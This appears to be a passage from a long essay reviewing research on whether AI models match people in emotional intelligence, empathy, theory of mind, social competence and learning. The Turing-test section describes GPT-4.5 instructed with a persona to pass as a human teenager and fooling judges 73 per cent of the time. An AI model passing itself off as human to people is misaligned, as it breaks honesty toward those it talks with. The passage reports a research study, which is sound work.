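| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for somebody in a difficult situation | 78% | 52% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | The emotion a situation would most likely cause, or what caused an emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | The two emotions that somebody in a longer story is feeling | 85% | 67% |
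| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | The thoughts they would have when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | What they would do about another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

In one item about understanding emotions, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must say whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In a management item, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's next meeting. The options include listening until he is calmer, cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him, and putting off the conversation. Because each of five approaches, from giving way to avoiding the problem, is correct in four of the 20 management items, a model can't score well on them just by being nice.

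These tests do not directly reward agreement with the majority, because their answer keys come from experts or psychological theories. A more serious worry is that the models memorised the answers, since the full item lists for both situational tests are available online. But the models did best on the regulation items, which copyright keeps out of print. Their scores therefore probably reflect substantial knowledge about emotions, not just memorised answers.

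The size of the gap is less certain. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the Geneva management items to 97 other people, who averaged 54 per cent instead of 45, which cuts the models' lead from 30 points to 21. Human scores on the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test also varied enough that about one person in six would equal the models' average.

The two workplace tests may also favour machines because their wording requires test-takers to say what they *would* think or do. A hot-tempered manager who knows it's better to stay calm may honestly choose "your boss is always unfair" and lose the point. A model's answer is more likely to describe what a sensible person would do. The comparison is then partly between people's habits and a machine's knowledge, so it is doubtful that equal scores would mean equal ability. The wording can't explain the whole gap, because test-takers choose the most effective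 action in the Situational Test of Emotion Management, and the models led by 26 points there too.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, and 467 people each took one original test and its new counterpart. Average scores were nearly the same, at 62 per cent on the originals and 63 per cent on the new versions, but this was partly luck, because large differences on two tests offset each other. People got 93 per cent on the new emotion management test and 69 per cent on the original, but only 47 per cent on the new version of the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, against 68 per cent on the original. Scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46 on average. Most of the new scenarios were not close copies of old ones, so ChatGPT-4 could invent emotional situations that make sense to people. It was much worse at judging how hard people would find them,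 so a publisher would have to try the items out first, as with items that people write.

### Faces, voices and live conversation

All these items come with the important facts already selected and put into words. The nurse has to work out unaided that the patient's short answers matter and the untouched magazine doesn't. The Geneva Emotional Competence Test has a subtest on recognising emotions from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues didn't use it, so their results don't cover this part of the job.

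They do mention earlier research in which software recognised emotions from video and sound about as accurately as people, even in natural recordings. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, has worked on such systems for nearly thirty years. In July 2026 he likewise told Ning and Yang (2026), in *美国国家工程院院士斯里·纳拉亚南：别把具身智能当成人*, that AI can interpret voices, facial expressions and bodily signals precisely. His first application, two decades earlier, studied couples in crisis, using language processing to follow what they said and computer vision to track whether they drew together or pulled apart. His experience makes his opinion useful, but he gave no scores.

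Accuracy scores in this field also depend on who supplies the correct labels. Barchard and Russell point out that a test-maker could ask the person in a photograph what they felt, but that person may have been posing or may be wrong about their own feelings. If onlookers supply the labels, a high score shows that the software agrees with onlookers. These sources can disagree, as when a patient says that everything is fine, a visitor thinks the patient is tired, and the nurse thinks the patient is afraid.

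In a live conversation, a nurse can test a guess about what a patient is feeling, which a recording doesn't allow. Mentioning tomorrow's operation and watching the patient's hand may settle in a few seconds what an hour of video would leave open. A system that labels emotions in clips well may or may not be good at choosing what to say next to find out how someone feels.

### Whether emotional intelligence requires feeling

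Narayanan is confident about machines' accuracy but thinks that they will never have human emotions. Many people would conclude that they can't be emotionally intelligent either:

1. Emotional intelligence requires feeling emotions.
2. Machines do not feel emotions.
3. So machines cannot be emotionally intelligent.

The first premise conflates two kinds of empathy that psychologists separate. *Tool or Companion?*, a 2026 paper on conversational AI, distinguishes affective empathy, sharing another person's emotion, from cognitive empathy, understanding it. If understanding an emotion depended on sharing it, people who lack affective empathy should also lack cognitive empathy.

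The case of a woman whom researchers call S.M. supports the premise less than it first seems to. A rare disease destroyed both of her amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain. She hardly ever feels fear, and she couldn't recognise it in photographs of faces either. In 2005, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she was missing information because she wasn't looking at the eyes, where much of the evidence of fear is. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as other people did, although she still felt little fear herself.

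Psychopathic offenders are a less clear example. In 1997 James Blair and colleagues found that pictures of people in distress made such offenders sweat less than other prisoners. In 2003 Rebecca Richell, Blair and others found that they were as good as other prisoners at judging what somebody was thinking or feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Together, these results suggest that they could recognise what people felt without being much moved by it. However, when Amy Dawel and colleagues pooled many studies in 2012, they found that people with psychopathic traits were somewhat worse on average at recognising several emotions. Sharing an emotion may therefore help a person recognise it, perhaps by making them pay attention, but it may not be necessary.

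Other people feel for someone but have trouble telling what that person feels. In 2008 Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed photographs of people in emotional situations to 17 adults with Asperger syndrome and 18 other adults. Those with Asperger syndrome were worse at saying what the people felt, but reported being just as moved. So feeling for someone is not enough to read their emotions well, and it can get in the way. A visitor who bursts into tears at the bedside may be too upset to notice that the patient wants quiet.

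A defender of the premise can reply that everyone in these studies had some feelings. S.M. knows joy and anger, and may have learned from them what emotions are like in general. So the human cases can't show that something that had never felt anything could understand emotions. The language models' scores are more relevant. If the written tests measure real understanding, then either such understanding doesn't require feeling or the models feel something. Anyone who thinks that understanding requires feeling and that the models feel nothing has to say that the tests don't measure real understanding, and should name a mistake that something without feelings would make in reading emotions.

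The premise does hold by definition for parts of the ability model. Brackett and Salovey describe the second ability as including being able to "generate, use, and feel emotion as necessary", and the fourth as including being open to one's own feelings and adjusting them. Something without feelings can't calm itself down, but it could still know how a person should do so. A written item, such as one asking for the best way to deal with irritation at a boss, can measure only that knowledge.

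Whether machines feel anything is an open question. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, reports that ChatGPT expressed sorrow at the authors' worries but also stated that it couldn't share feelings as humans do. Neither statement is good evidence of what it feels, if anything, because models learn to talk about emotions from people's writing, and developers can train them to describe themselves in chosen ways. For reading emotions and giving advice about them, the argument fails at its first premise, whether or not machines feel anything.

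### Identical replies with different labels

A comforter's feelings may matter to the person being comforted, even if they make no difference to the words. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested this in nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but only some people believed this. The rest believed that another participant had written theirs.

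People who thought a human had written to them rated the reply as more empathic. The two groups' averages differed by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.34). If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who thought a human wrote the reply will give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time. For feelings of mutual warmth and trust, the effect was 0.43. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a Stanford student's repeat of the study with a different language model and 272 people, reports an effect on empathy of 0.47. These effects are modest but appear to be real.

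Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* found that people rated AI-written messages focused on understanding their situation almost the same whether the messages were labeled as human or AI. Messages about sharing their feelings or caring about them were rated higher when people thought a human had written them. This makes sense if people believe that a machine can work out that they are sad but can't feel sad for them.

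Other experiments vary who actually wrote the replies, and those written by AI usually get higher ratings. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to somebody else's experience. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. People who receive the replies can react similarly. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that varied both the real author and the label. People who had described a problem of their own felt better understood by replies that an AI had actually written, but gave lower ratings to replies labelled as AI.

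In the first study by Wenger and colleagues, 152 people imagined painful situations, such as arriving to visit a father who had just died, and picked a reply from one of two decks, truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". People chose the human deck more often, but they rated the AI's replies more highly when they chose them. Three further studies found the same pattern, including one in which people described experiences of their own.

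Rubin and colleagues kept the author the same, so the difference they found comes from people's beliefs about who wrote to them, not from the quality of the writing. It would remain however skilled the machine became. Experiments that compare real authors do test skill, and their results favour AI, at least for a short written message to a stranger.

That test is narrow and puts the humans at a disadvantage. The human replies in Wenger and colleagues' first study came from five undergraduates writing to imaginary people, whereas a friend would have known the father. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, identify ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what somebody said and telling them that their feelings are valid, and suggest that models do well by consistently following a template that people like. In APS's *Seeking Empathy in the Age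 of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton offers a related explanation, comparing a model's reply to the average of many people's guesses at the weight of a cow, which is usually better than most of the individual guesses. A template that is excellent at first can become irritating with repetition, but few experiments would reveal this. APS Observer's *Teaching*, a column on a 2026 review of 23 studies, notes that many of them were short.

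### What empathy costs the giver

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who worked on the Rubin experiments, thinks that people devalue empathy from AI because it takes no effort. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she argues that empathy changes what people expect of each other. Listening to somebody's troubles takes time and effort, which people seldom spend on those they don't care about, so a friend who listens gives some evidence that they will be willing to help later. A message that took no effort gives no such evidence, however kind it sounds. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied the effort people made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support others felt.

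This explains a lot, including why people in Rubin and colleagues' studies thought less of a "human" reply if they suspected that an AI had helped. But it doesn't explain everything. The supposed human author was a stranger whom participants had no reason to expect to meet again, so they had hardly any future commitment to predict. Some people were willing to wait for a human who would only read their story and never reply. In *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the research, a few would have waited up to two years. They seem to have wanted another person to know what had happened to them, which is different from wanting a reliable ally. Perry could answer that people's reactions come from ordinary life, where they will usually see the listener again, and carry over to experiments where they won't.

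In 2024, Inzlicht and colleagues replied to Perry's earlier argument that AI would never convey the essence of human empathy. They set aside whether a machine's empathy is real and ask what it does for the person who receives it. They see the effort human empathy takes as largely a drawback, because it leads people to avoid empathy, run out of it, and save it for friends and members of their own group. An AI is available to one lonely stranger after another, at any hour. Their claim that ChatGPT is also free of favouritism rests mainly on their own informal trials, so it needs better evidence.

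Inzlicht and colleagues concede part of Perry's case. They say people may feel most cared for when somebody has chosen to make an effort for them in particular, but call this an open empirical question. They also warn that people who get used to tireless sympathy from an AI may find their friends' limited sympathy disappointing, and that an AI that sympathises with everything may encourage somebody to treat others badly. This second danger is a matter of competence as well as ethics, because managing another person's emotions well sometimes means saying something unwelcome. Ratings taken a minute after a reply will tend to favour comforters who never say anything unwelcome.

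The two sides are mostly talking about different benefits. A person can feel better tonight without anyone having made a sacrifice, but learning who will be there next month probably requires one. A nurse on a single shift mainly provides the first benefit, so Perry's argument gives less reason to keep a machine from the bedside than to keep one from replacing a friend. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, another reply to Perry, adds that empathy's value can't depend only on what the recipient believes about its source, because a parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. That is a fair objection to relying on ratings alone, but it doesn't settle the matter in favour of machines, since much of the good comes from what the parent does afterwards.

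## Social competence

Social competence is the ability to deal with people who have beliefs, plans and customs of their own. It includes knowing what others believe and want, acting well in a live exchange, and belonging to a group whose norms one helps to keep up. The nurse may need all three if, besides calming the patient, she has to tell the patient's sister that the surgeon has moved the operation from eight to noon. She has to realise that the sister still thinks it is at eight, choose a moment when the sister isn't talking, and break the news in the way people on that ward usually do. A person can be good at one of these and poor at another; some novelists, for example, write about people with great understanding but handle conversation badly.

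### Knowing what others believe

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know, believe and want *theory of mind*. They usually test it with a false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. The best-known version goes as follows:

1. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back.
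4. The tester asks where Sally will look for the marble.

The right answer is the basket. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work, because if the marble had stayed put, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without thinking about Sally. Most children pass from about age four or five.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, solved theory-of-mind tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. He concluded that we must either credit language models with theory of mind or doubt the tests we use on children. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested the model on slightly altered versions of Kosinski's stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99 per cent probability that she believes it holds chocolate.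 When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the probability was still 95 per cent. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and the model predicted that Mark himself would think the cat was in the basket.

Ullman argued that a few failures of this kind should outweigh many successes. If a pupil gets a hundred easy multiplications right but has no idea how to do 213 × 261, the pupil has probably memorised the answers. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, because a test can work well for children and badly for a system that may have learned the usual answers from text.

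Kosinski's 2024 version partly answered this objection. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. To pass a task, a model had to answer eight variants correctly, including some in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds.

Ullman had also assumed that his changes wouldn't trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did poorly, but because people failed too, such failures are much weaker evidence that a model lacks something every person has. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, traced many of the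 models' errors on the transparent bag to a lack of the common-sense knowledge that someone who sees a clear container will recognise what is in it. Ullman could answer that knowing what people learn by looking is a large part of theory of mind.

Strachan and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs, hints and irony, but worse at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, not knowing that they are new. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear. When they asked whether she more likely knew or didn't, it was right every time. It had made the inference but avoided committing to it, so its original low score reflected caution more than poor social understanding.

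The newest tests require a model to use its knowledge of other minds, not just report it. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models in a text game with a teammate and opponents. Characters walk in and out of a room while others move objects between containers, and at the end one character has to say what a certain container holds. The model can tell or ask another character something, which loses it half a point, or pass without a penalty. Telling a teammate what is in the container is therefore worthwhile only if the teammate is wrong about it.

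Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to choose immediately, without writing out their reasoning. Under the same condition, the most recent models matched people at judging what others knew, but not at recognising their own ignorance. The best models were nearly perfect when they could reason first. When models chose immediately, extra changes in what somebody knew lowered their scores, while extra events that changed nobody's beliefs made no consistent difference. This pattern is expected of a system that tracks beliefs and is hard to explain by memorised stories. The human baseline came from only ten people, whom Ackerman recruited through online groups on AI alignment, so it shows that people can do the task but not how well they typically do it.

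Models can now match people on tasks like these, but they may do so by a different process. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal components of two fairly small models. They used pairs of stories that differed in one respect, such as whether a character saw the object move. They took one component's output from the first story, inserted it into the model's processing of the second, and measured how much the model's answer changed. One group of components signaled that the character's beliefs were out of date. A later group then retrieved the old or the new location.

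The researchers repeated this with a photograph taken before the object moved, and with computer code in which one list either is or isn't a separate copy of another. The model used largely the same components for these tasks. A signal from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal from the belief stories did. In people, by contrast, an area towards the back of the right side of the brain responds much more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs.

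The difference between tracking beliefs and tracking old photographs matters only if it leads to different mistakes. A photograph becomes outdated only when the scene changes, but a belief can also be wrong because someone misheard, hoped for the best or wasn't paying attention. A system that treated beliefs only as old photographs would do well with Sally, whose belief is out of date, and badly with a patient who has convinced himself that his operation is minor. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs, and larger models may work differently.

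### Acting well in a live exchange

The Sally-Anne test does not involve a live exchange, where each person's move changes what the other should do next and there is little time to think. Google DeepMind set out ten abilities for measuring progress towards general AI, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) listed social cognition among the five that most lacked good tests.

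The best-known live test is Turing's, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell machine from person. In an easier form, the judge has only one partner. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that judges thought GPT-4 was human 54 per cent of the time and thought real people were human 67 per cent of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then ran the harder version of the test. The judge had a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other, both trying to seem human, and after five minutes had to pick the human. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online recruitment site, and they played 1,023 games that counted. If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, they would pick it as the human in half of its games.

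| Machine | Games in which the judge picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a page of instructions telling the model to be a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, mostly answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't know very much. Without it, the model was told only that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge, along with the rules and some recent news. The persona therefore doubled GPT-4.5's success without adding to what the model knew about people. Jones and Bergen call the choice between crediting the model and crediting whoever wrote its instructions "a distinction without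 a difference". That is fair if we want to know whether a machine can pass, but the distinction matters more if we want to know whether the model could work out unaided how to come across well.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real person, so they must have had a mistaken idea of how people and machines write. Some chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't explain the result, since the machine had to seem more human than a real person to be chosen. But a trick that exploits what judges expect of AI could make a machine seem more human than a person, especially as nobody had coached the real people.

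The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages, and mostly small talk. Judges did best when they said something bizarre to see how their partner would react, but few tried it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a machine can carry on a brief chat with a stranger, but it did not test how a machine would handle a quarrel, someone's long illness or a person who needed something from it.

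Games with stakes test more of a person's or agent's social competence than small talk does. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a game in which an employee repeatedly chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the other player would interpret its behaviour. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while three older models earned less. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying cunning, GPT-5 did better than people. But people had three or four seconds for each choice, whereas GPT-5 could reason before it moved. The time limit is realistic for a conversation, but it makes the comparison less informative about who understands opponents better.

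The older models earned more in the employment game when they were asked to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own, and GPT-4.1's earnings rose to the human level. Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings rose even though its predictions were less accurate than coin tosses. Good results in such a game therefore don't always come from predicting the opponent's moves accurately.

These games reward outwitting somebody, but social competence also includes working with others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly". Cooperating means giving something up for a shared gain, while coordinating means settling on compatible choices, as two people do when they want to spend the evening together but prefer different films. Elif Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 did badly in a game of this kind. People soon take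 turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, even with a partner who alternated. It improved when the researchers had it predict the partner's choice first, so it could apparently detect the pattern but didn't act on it.

In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators reached more deals, as they do in human bargaining. But because both sides were AI, the result doesn't show how these negotiators would do against an experienced human buyer.

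In a conversation among several people, a participant must also decide whether to speak at all. An ordinary chatbot doesn't make this decision, because its software calls for a reply to every message. Ackerman's game gives models the choice, and so provides some evidence of how they handle it. Without time to reason, they tended to tell whoever was about to answer what was in the container, even when that person already knew or was an opponent. When they could reason first, they mostly avoided this mistake. In 2025, Xingyu Liu and colleagues built a chatbot that silently drafts things it might say in a group and speaks only when it has a good enough reason. People judged its turn-taking more appropriate than that of earlier systems, but they were not comparing it with a tactful person.

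Conversation also requires good timing. Tanya Stivers and colleagues found in 2009 that the typical gap between speakers in ten languages was about a fifth of a second, so people must start planning a reply before the other person has finished. Some speech models can now answer that quickly. It is harder to tell whether a frightened patient who stops talking has finished or is working up to saying more. The 2025 Turing test did not measure timing, because a formula delayed each of the machine's messages to imitate reading, thinking and typing, so that a reply of 30 characters took more than ten seconds.

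Knorr, Bremer and colleagues (2025), in *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents*, tested timing in movement. Two players with identical on-screen bodies mirrored each other's arm movements in virtual reality, and one of them might be a neural network. People correctly identified whether their partner was a human or a network in 74 per cent of trials. The network moved more slowly than people did, and when it followed, it lagged further behind and by a more constant amount. People evidently noticed when something in the movement was off, although a short, variable lag is not a deep social skill. They also rated the network's performance lower when it led or improvised with them.

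### Belonging to a community

Harry Collins, the sociologist who thought that computers would never drive, locates human intelligence in society, not in the brain, as he told an interviewer for BCS's *Artifictional intelligence*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Being fluent in a practice, such as physics or nursing, means knowing what its practitioners would accept in cases that nobody has met before.
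2. No written rules settle those cases. The practitioners settle them among themselves, and their standards shift as they do so.
3. Somebody can keep up with these standards only through socialisation, that is, by sharing in the community's life.
4. So a machine that doesn't share in that life can't be fluent in the practice.

In *Artificial Intelligence, language and the net*, a talk to software testers, Collins (2017) explains that people can share in a community's life by talking with its members, and that this doesn't take much of a body. If it did, he says, physically disabled people would be stupid. He calls what an outsider can gain in this way interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a practice as its members do without being able to carry it out.

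Collins tested the idea on himself. After studying gravitational-wave physicists for decades, he answered a set of questions about their field, and so did one of the physicists. *Faking versus making* reports that others in the field wrote the questions and that both men had to answer without looking anything up. Nine specialists then compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell who was who, and two took Collins for the physicist.

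This is an imitation game like Turing's, but the judges are members of a community, which makes it much harder to pass by chatting. Collins and colleagues also ran it on colour vision and perfect pitch in 2006. Colour-blind people could pass as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch couldn't pass as people who have it. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colours, whereas few people grow up surrounded by talk of perfect pitch. This supports Collins's view that people acquire this kind of fluency from conversation, without needing the experience itself.

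It also weakens the case against language models. If talk alone can make an outsider fluent, a system that has learned from a vast amount of the community's language should get much of the way to fluency. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, acknowledges "startling improvements" in how machines handle language, and their potential to keep up with changing human knowledge. He still denies that training on text is socialisation in the full sense, because children pick up a moral outlook with their first words, while developers add one to a language model afterwards by correcting it. He allows that machines might one day acquire an equivalent of that upbringing if they understand speech and recognise objects well enough, so his argument describes a current gap rather than a limit in principle.

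Collins and Thorne, in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, give an example of knowledge that text may leave out. When gravitational-wave physicists explained how they had decided to ignore a paper from the fringes of their field, their reasons came largely from what they had picked up by talking to one another. Little of that talk reaches print, so a model that has read every published paper could give the fringe paper more credit than any insider would.

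This is a real weakness, but more access to information could repair much of it. Suppose the nurses on a ward agree at a shift change to stop mentioning waiting times to an anxious patient. A machine that had read only the written protocols would get this wrong, as would a nurse from another ward. A machine that had heard the meeting would have the same information as the nurses, but it would still need to apply the agreement sensibly, and models remain uneven at this. The best model scored 72 per cent on the benchmark in *ZenGen* (2026), which covers negotiation, trust and reasoning about norms. Part of the difficulty is that models must avoid applying a general moral rule where someone's role or institution calls for something else. But without people's scores on the same questions, we can't tell whether 72 per cent falls short of human ability.

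Members of a group learn its norms and also maintain them by correcting one another. When a junior nurse jokes within a patient's hearing, a colleague's frown may be enough to stop it, partly because the junior cares what the colleague thinks and may one day correct the colleague in turn. A machine could detect the same lapse and point it out, but this would count as a colleague's rebuke only if the nurses accepted that the machine had standing to object. Otherwise it would be more like a smoke alarm. The claim that a machine cannot correct nurses as a colleague does is therefore a participation claim, though an unusual one, because the nurses could change their minds about the machine's standing.

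Machines can influence norms without such standing. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found in 2024 that speakers in academic talks on YouTube had used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often since its release. Collins worries that machines will socialise us in this way. But the speakers were copying a habit of wording, and nothing suggests that they thought they owed it to ChatGPT to use those words.

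### Understanding that arises between people

The accounts so far treat social understanding as something each person brings to an interaction. The philosopher Hanne De Jaegher and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2007 that some of it arises in the interaction itself. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor may keep stepping to the same side, so that their interaction produces a pattern neither of them wants. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call the productive version of this *participatory sense-making*. *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues, 2016) describes it as people coordinating their activity in a way that changes how each of them makes sense of things and opens up meanings that neither could have reached alone.

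Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart devised an experiment that shows how this might work, called perceptual crossing. Two people in separate rooms each use a mouse to move along the same invisible line, whose ends join up. Whenever a player meets something, a device taps the player's finger. There are three things to meet, and all of them feel the same:

- an object that stays still
- the other player
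- a lure that copies the other player's movements at a fixed distance

When the two players meet, both feel it, but when a player meets the other's lure, only that player feels it. Each player has to click whenever they think they have found the other.

Most clicks were correct, even though players were about as likely to click on the lure as on the person after any single contact. They clicked on the person more often because they met each other far more often than they met the lure. A player who feels a tap tends to turn back to find out what caused it. When two players meet, both turn back, so they keep meeting. The lure doesn't turn back, because its owner has felt nothing, and it soon drifts away. Neither player could tell the person from the lure alone, so their success depended on both of them turning back.

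Critics answered that this doesn't amount to social *understanding*, since players who clicked at random would also have been right most of the time because most of their contacts were with each other. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, responded by making the task cooperative. They told 17 pairs to help each other and allowed each player one click per round. Median accuracy was 92 per cent, and a contact with the partner was now nearly twice as likely to lead to a click as a contact with the lure. Players often clicked within two seconds of each other, though neither could tell when the other had clicked. They reported the clearest sense of the other's presence in rounds where both were right.

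Froese and colleagues conclude that the recognition was a single process that the two players shared. The near-simultaneous clicks are weaker evidence of this than they seem, since both players felt the same contacts at the same moments, and two separate detectors with the same input would also tend to go off together. The experiment establishes that people could recognise each other by taking turns, and that this required a partner who responded. Whether the interaction *is* part of the understanding or only makes it possible may be partly a question of wording.

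The design is especially useful for testing machines because the players can't reveal what they are through faces, voices or knowledge. An experimenter can replace one player with a program connected to the same line, which receives only the taps and moves left or right at human speed. After each round, the partner says whether the other player was a person. Barone, Bedia and Gomila (2020), in *A Minimal Turing Test*, ran a similar test with 70 students, who heard a sound instead of feeling a tap. Their partner was a live person, a program that moved steadily back and forth, or a recording of a person from an earlier round.

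| Partner | Rounds in which students said "person" (sound only, first block) |
|---|---|
| Live person | 59% |
| Recording of a person | 68% |
| Swinging program | 34% |

Students took the recording for a live person at least as often as they did an actual person, even though the recording couldn't respond to anything. Only 11 per cent of their later explanations rested fully on whether the two players reacted to each other, and another 16 per cent did so partly or inconsistently. The remaining 73 per cent cited other things, such as the pattern of sounds or the speed of the movements. A program with no social ability could therefore pass by behaving irregularly, so judges' verdicts alone are a poor measure of social competence. A better measure would be whether, under the cooperative rules, a person and a program find each other and develop turn-taking as often as two people do.

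There is no obvious reason why a program should fail at this game. Turning back after each contact is a very simple rule, and researchers have already simulated pairs of artificial agents that play the game. If success depends largely on how the players interact, each needs less individual ability, so the interaction account in one respect makes social competence easier for machines to match. However, De Jaegher and Di Paolo's theory defines social interaction as something between autonomous agents, and autonomy in their sense requires a system that keeps itself going, as living things do. A program wouldn't qualify, however well it played. If its human partner found it as easily as they would find a person, and felt its presence as clearly, a defender of the theory would have to explain what the interaction lacked other than a second living thing.

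## Learning from experience, invention and self-knowledge

Some abilities that people consider beyond machines require neither manual skill nor social interaction. A nurse learns from experience when she notices over several nights that a patient sleeps badly after a certain tablet. She may have to invent something when a drip stand breaks and there is no spare. She also needs to know when she is unsure what is wrong and should call a doctor. Two of these abilities, invention and self-awareness, are among the four ingredients that Pothos and Widdows listed.

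### How children find out what makes things happen

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that young children learn in a way that today's AI does not. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) compares language models to stone soup, after the folk tale in which travellers claim to make soup from stones while villagers supply the real ingredients. In her view, the models owe their power to the millions of people whose writing and corrections went into them. She distinguishes imitation, which is learning what others already know, from innovation, which is finding out something new. In a 2026 talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she said that four-year-olds are "incredibly good" at thinking of something new, adults less so, and large models "terrible."

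Some of her main evidence comes from the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when the right blocks are on it. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) describes an experiment with two possible rules. Either a single block of the right kind sets off the box, or it takes a combination of blocks.

1. Some participants saw single blocks set off the box, and others saw that only a combination did.
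2. Everyone then saw new blocks, with results that fitted either rule.
3. The experimenter asked them to make the box go.

Anyone who had learned the general rule from the first blocks could apply it to the new ones. Children and adults both initially expected the single-block rule, and did equally well when it was true. When the box needed combinations, children were much better than adults at working out that rule. Gopnik's team found the same pattern among low-income families in Peru.

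Gopnik explains the result by a trade-off well known in computer science. A learner who makes only small changes to a current idea gets usable results quickly but may miss a much better idea further away. Trying unlikely ideas wastes time but may uncover it. It often works best to search widely first and narrow down later, and she thinks childhood evolved for the wide search, while adults provide the food. In another of her experiments, caution kept adults from learning the rule. After losing a reward on one black striped block, they avoided all black blocks and never discovered that the spotted ones gave rewards. Preschoolers kept trying everything and learned the rule.

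This is a convincing account of what children are good at, but it gives no reason why a machine couldn't search widely too. Early tests did support Gopnik's view. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) reports that language models and other AI systems struggled with a virtual blicket detector. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a later finding that language-model agents reliably identified single-block rules but failed on rules that involved combinations of blocks. Adults make the same mistake, so this failure can't show that machines lack something all people have.

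By June 2026 one model had largely overcome it. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Gopnik, let adults and six language models choose their own tests in a text game. Two of four objects were "nexioms", and depending on the rule, a machine turned on with either nexiom or only with both. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, there were 32 explanations to consider. Each test showed only whether the machine turned on, so no strategy could guarantee finding the right explanation in fewer than five tests.

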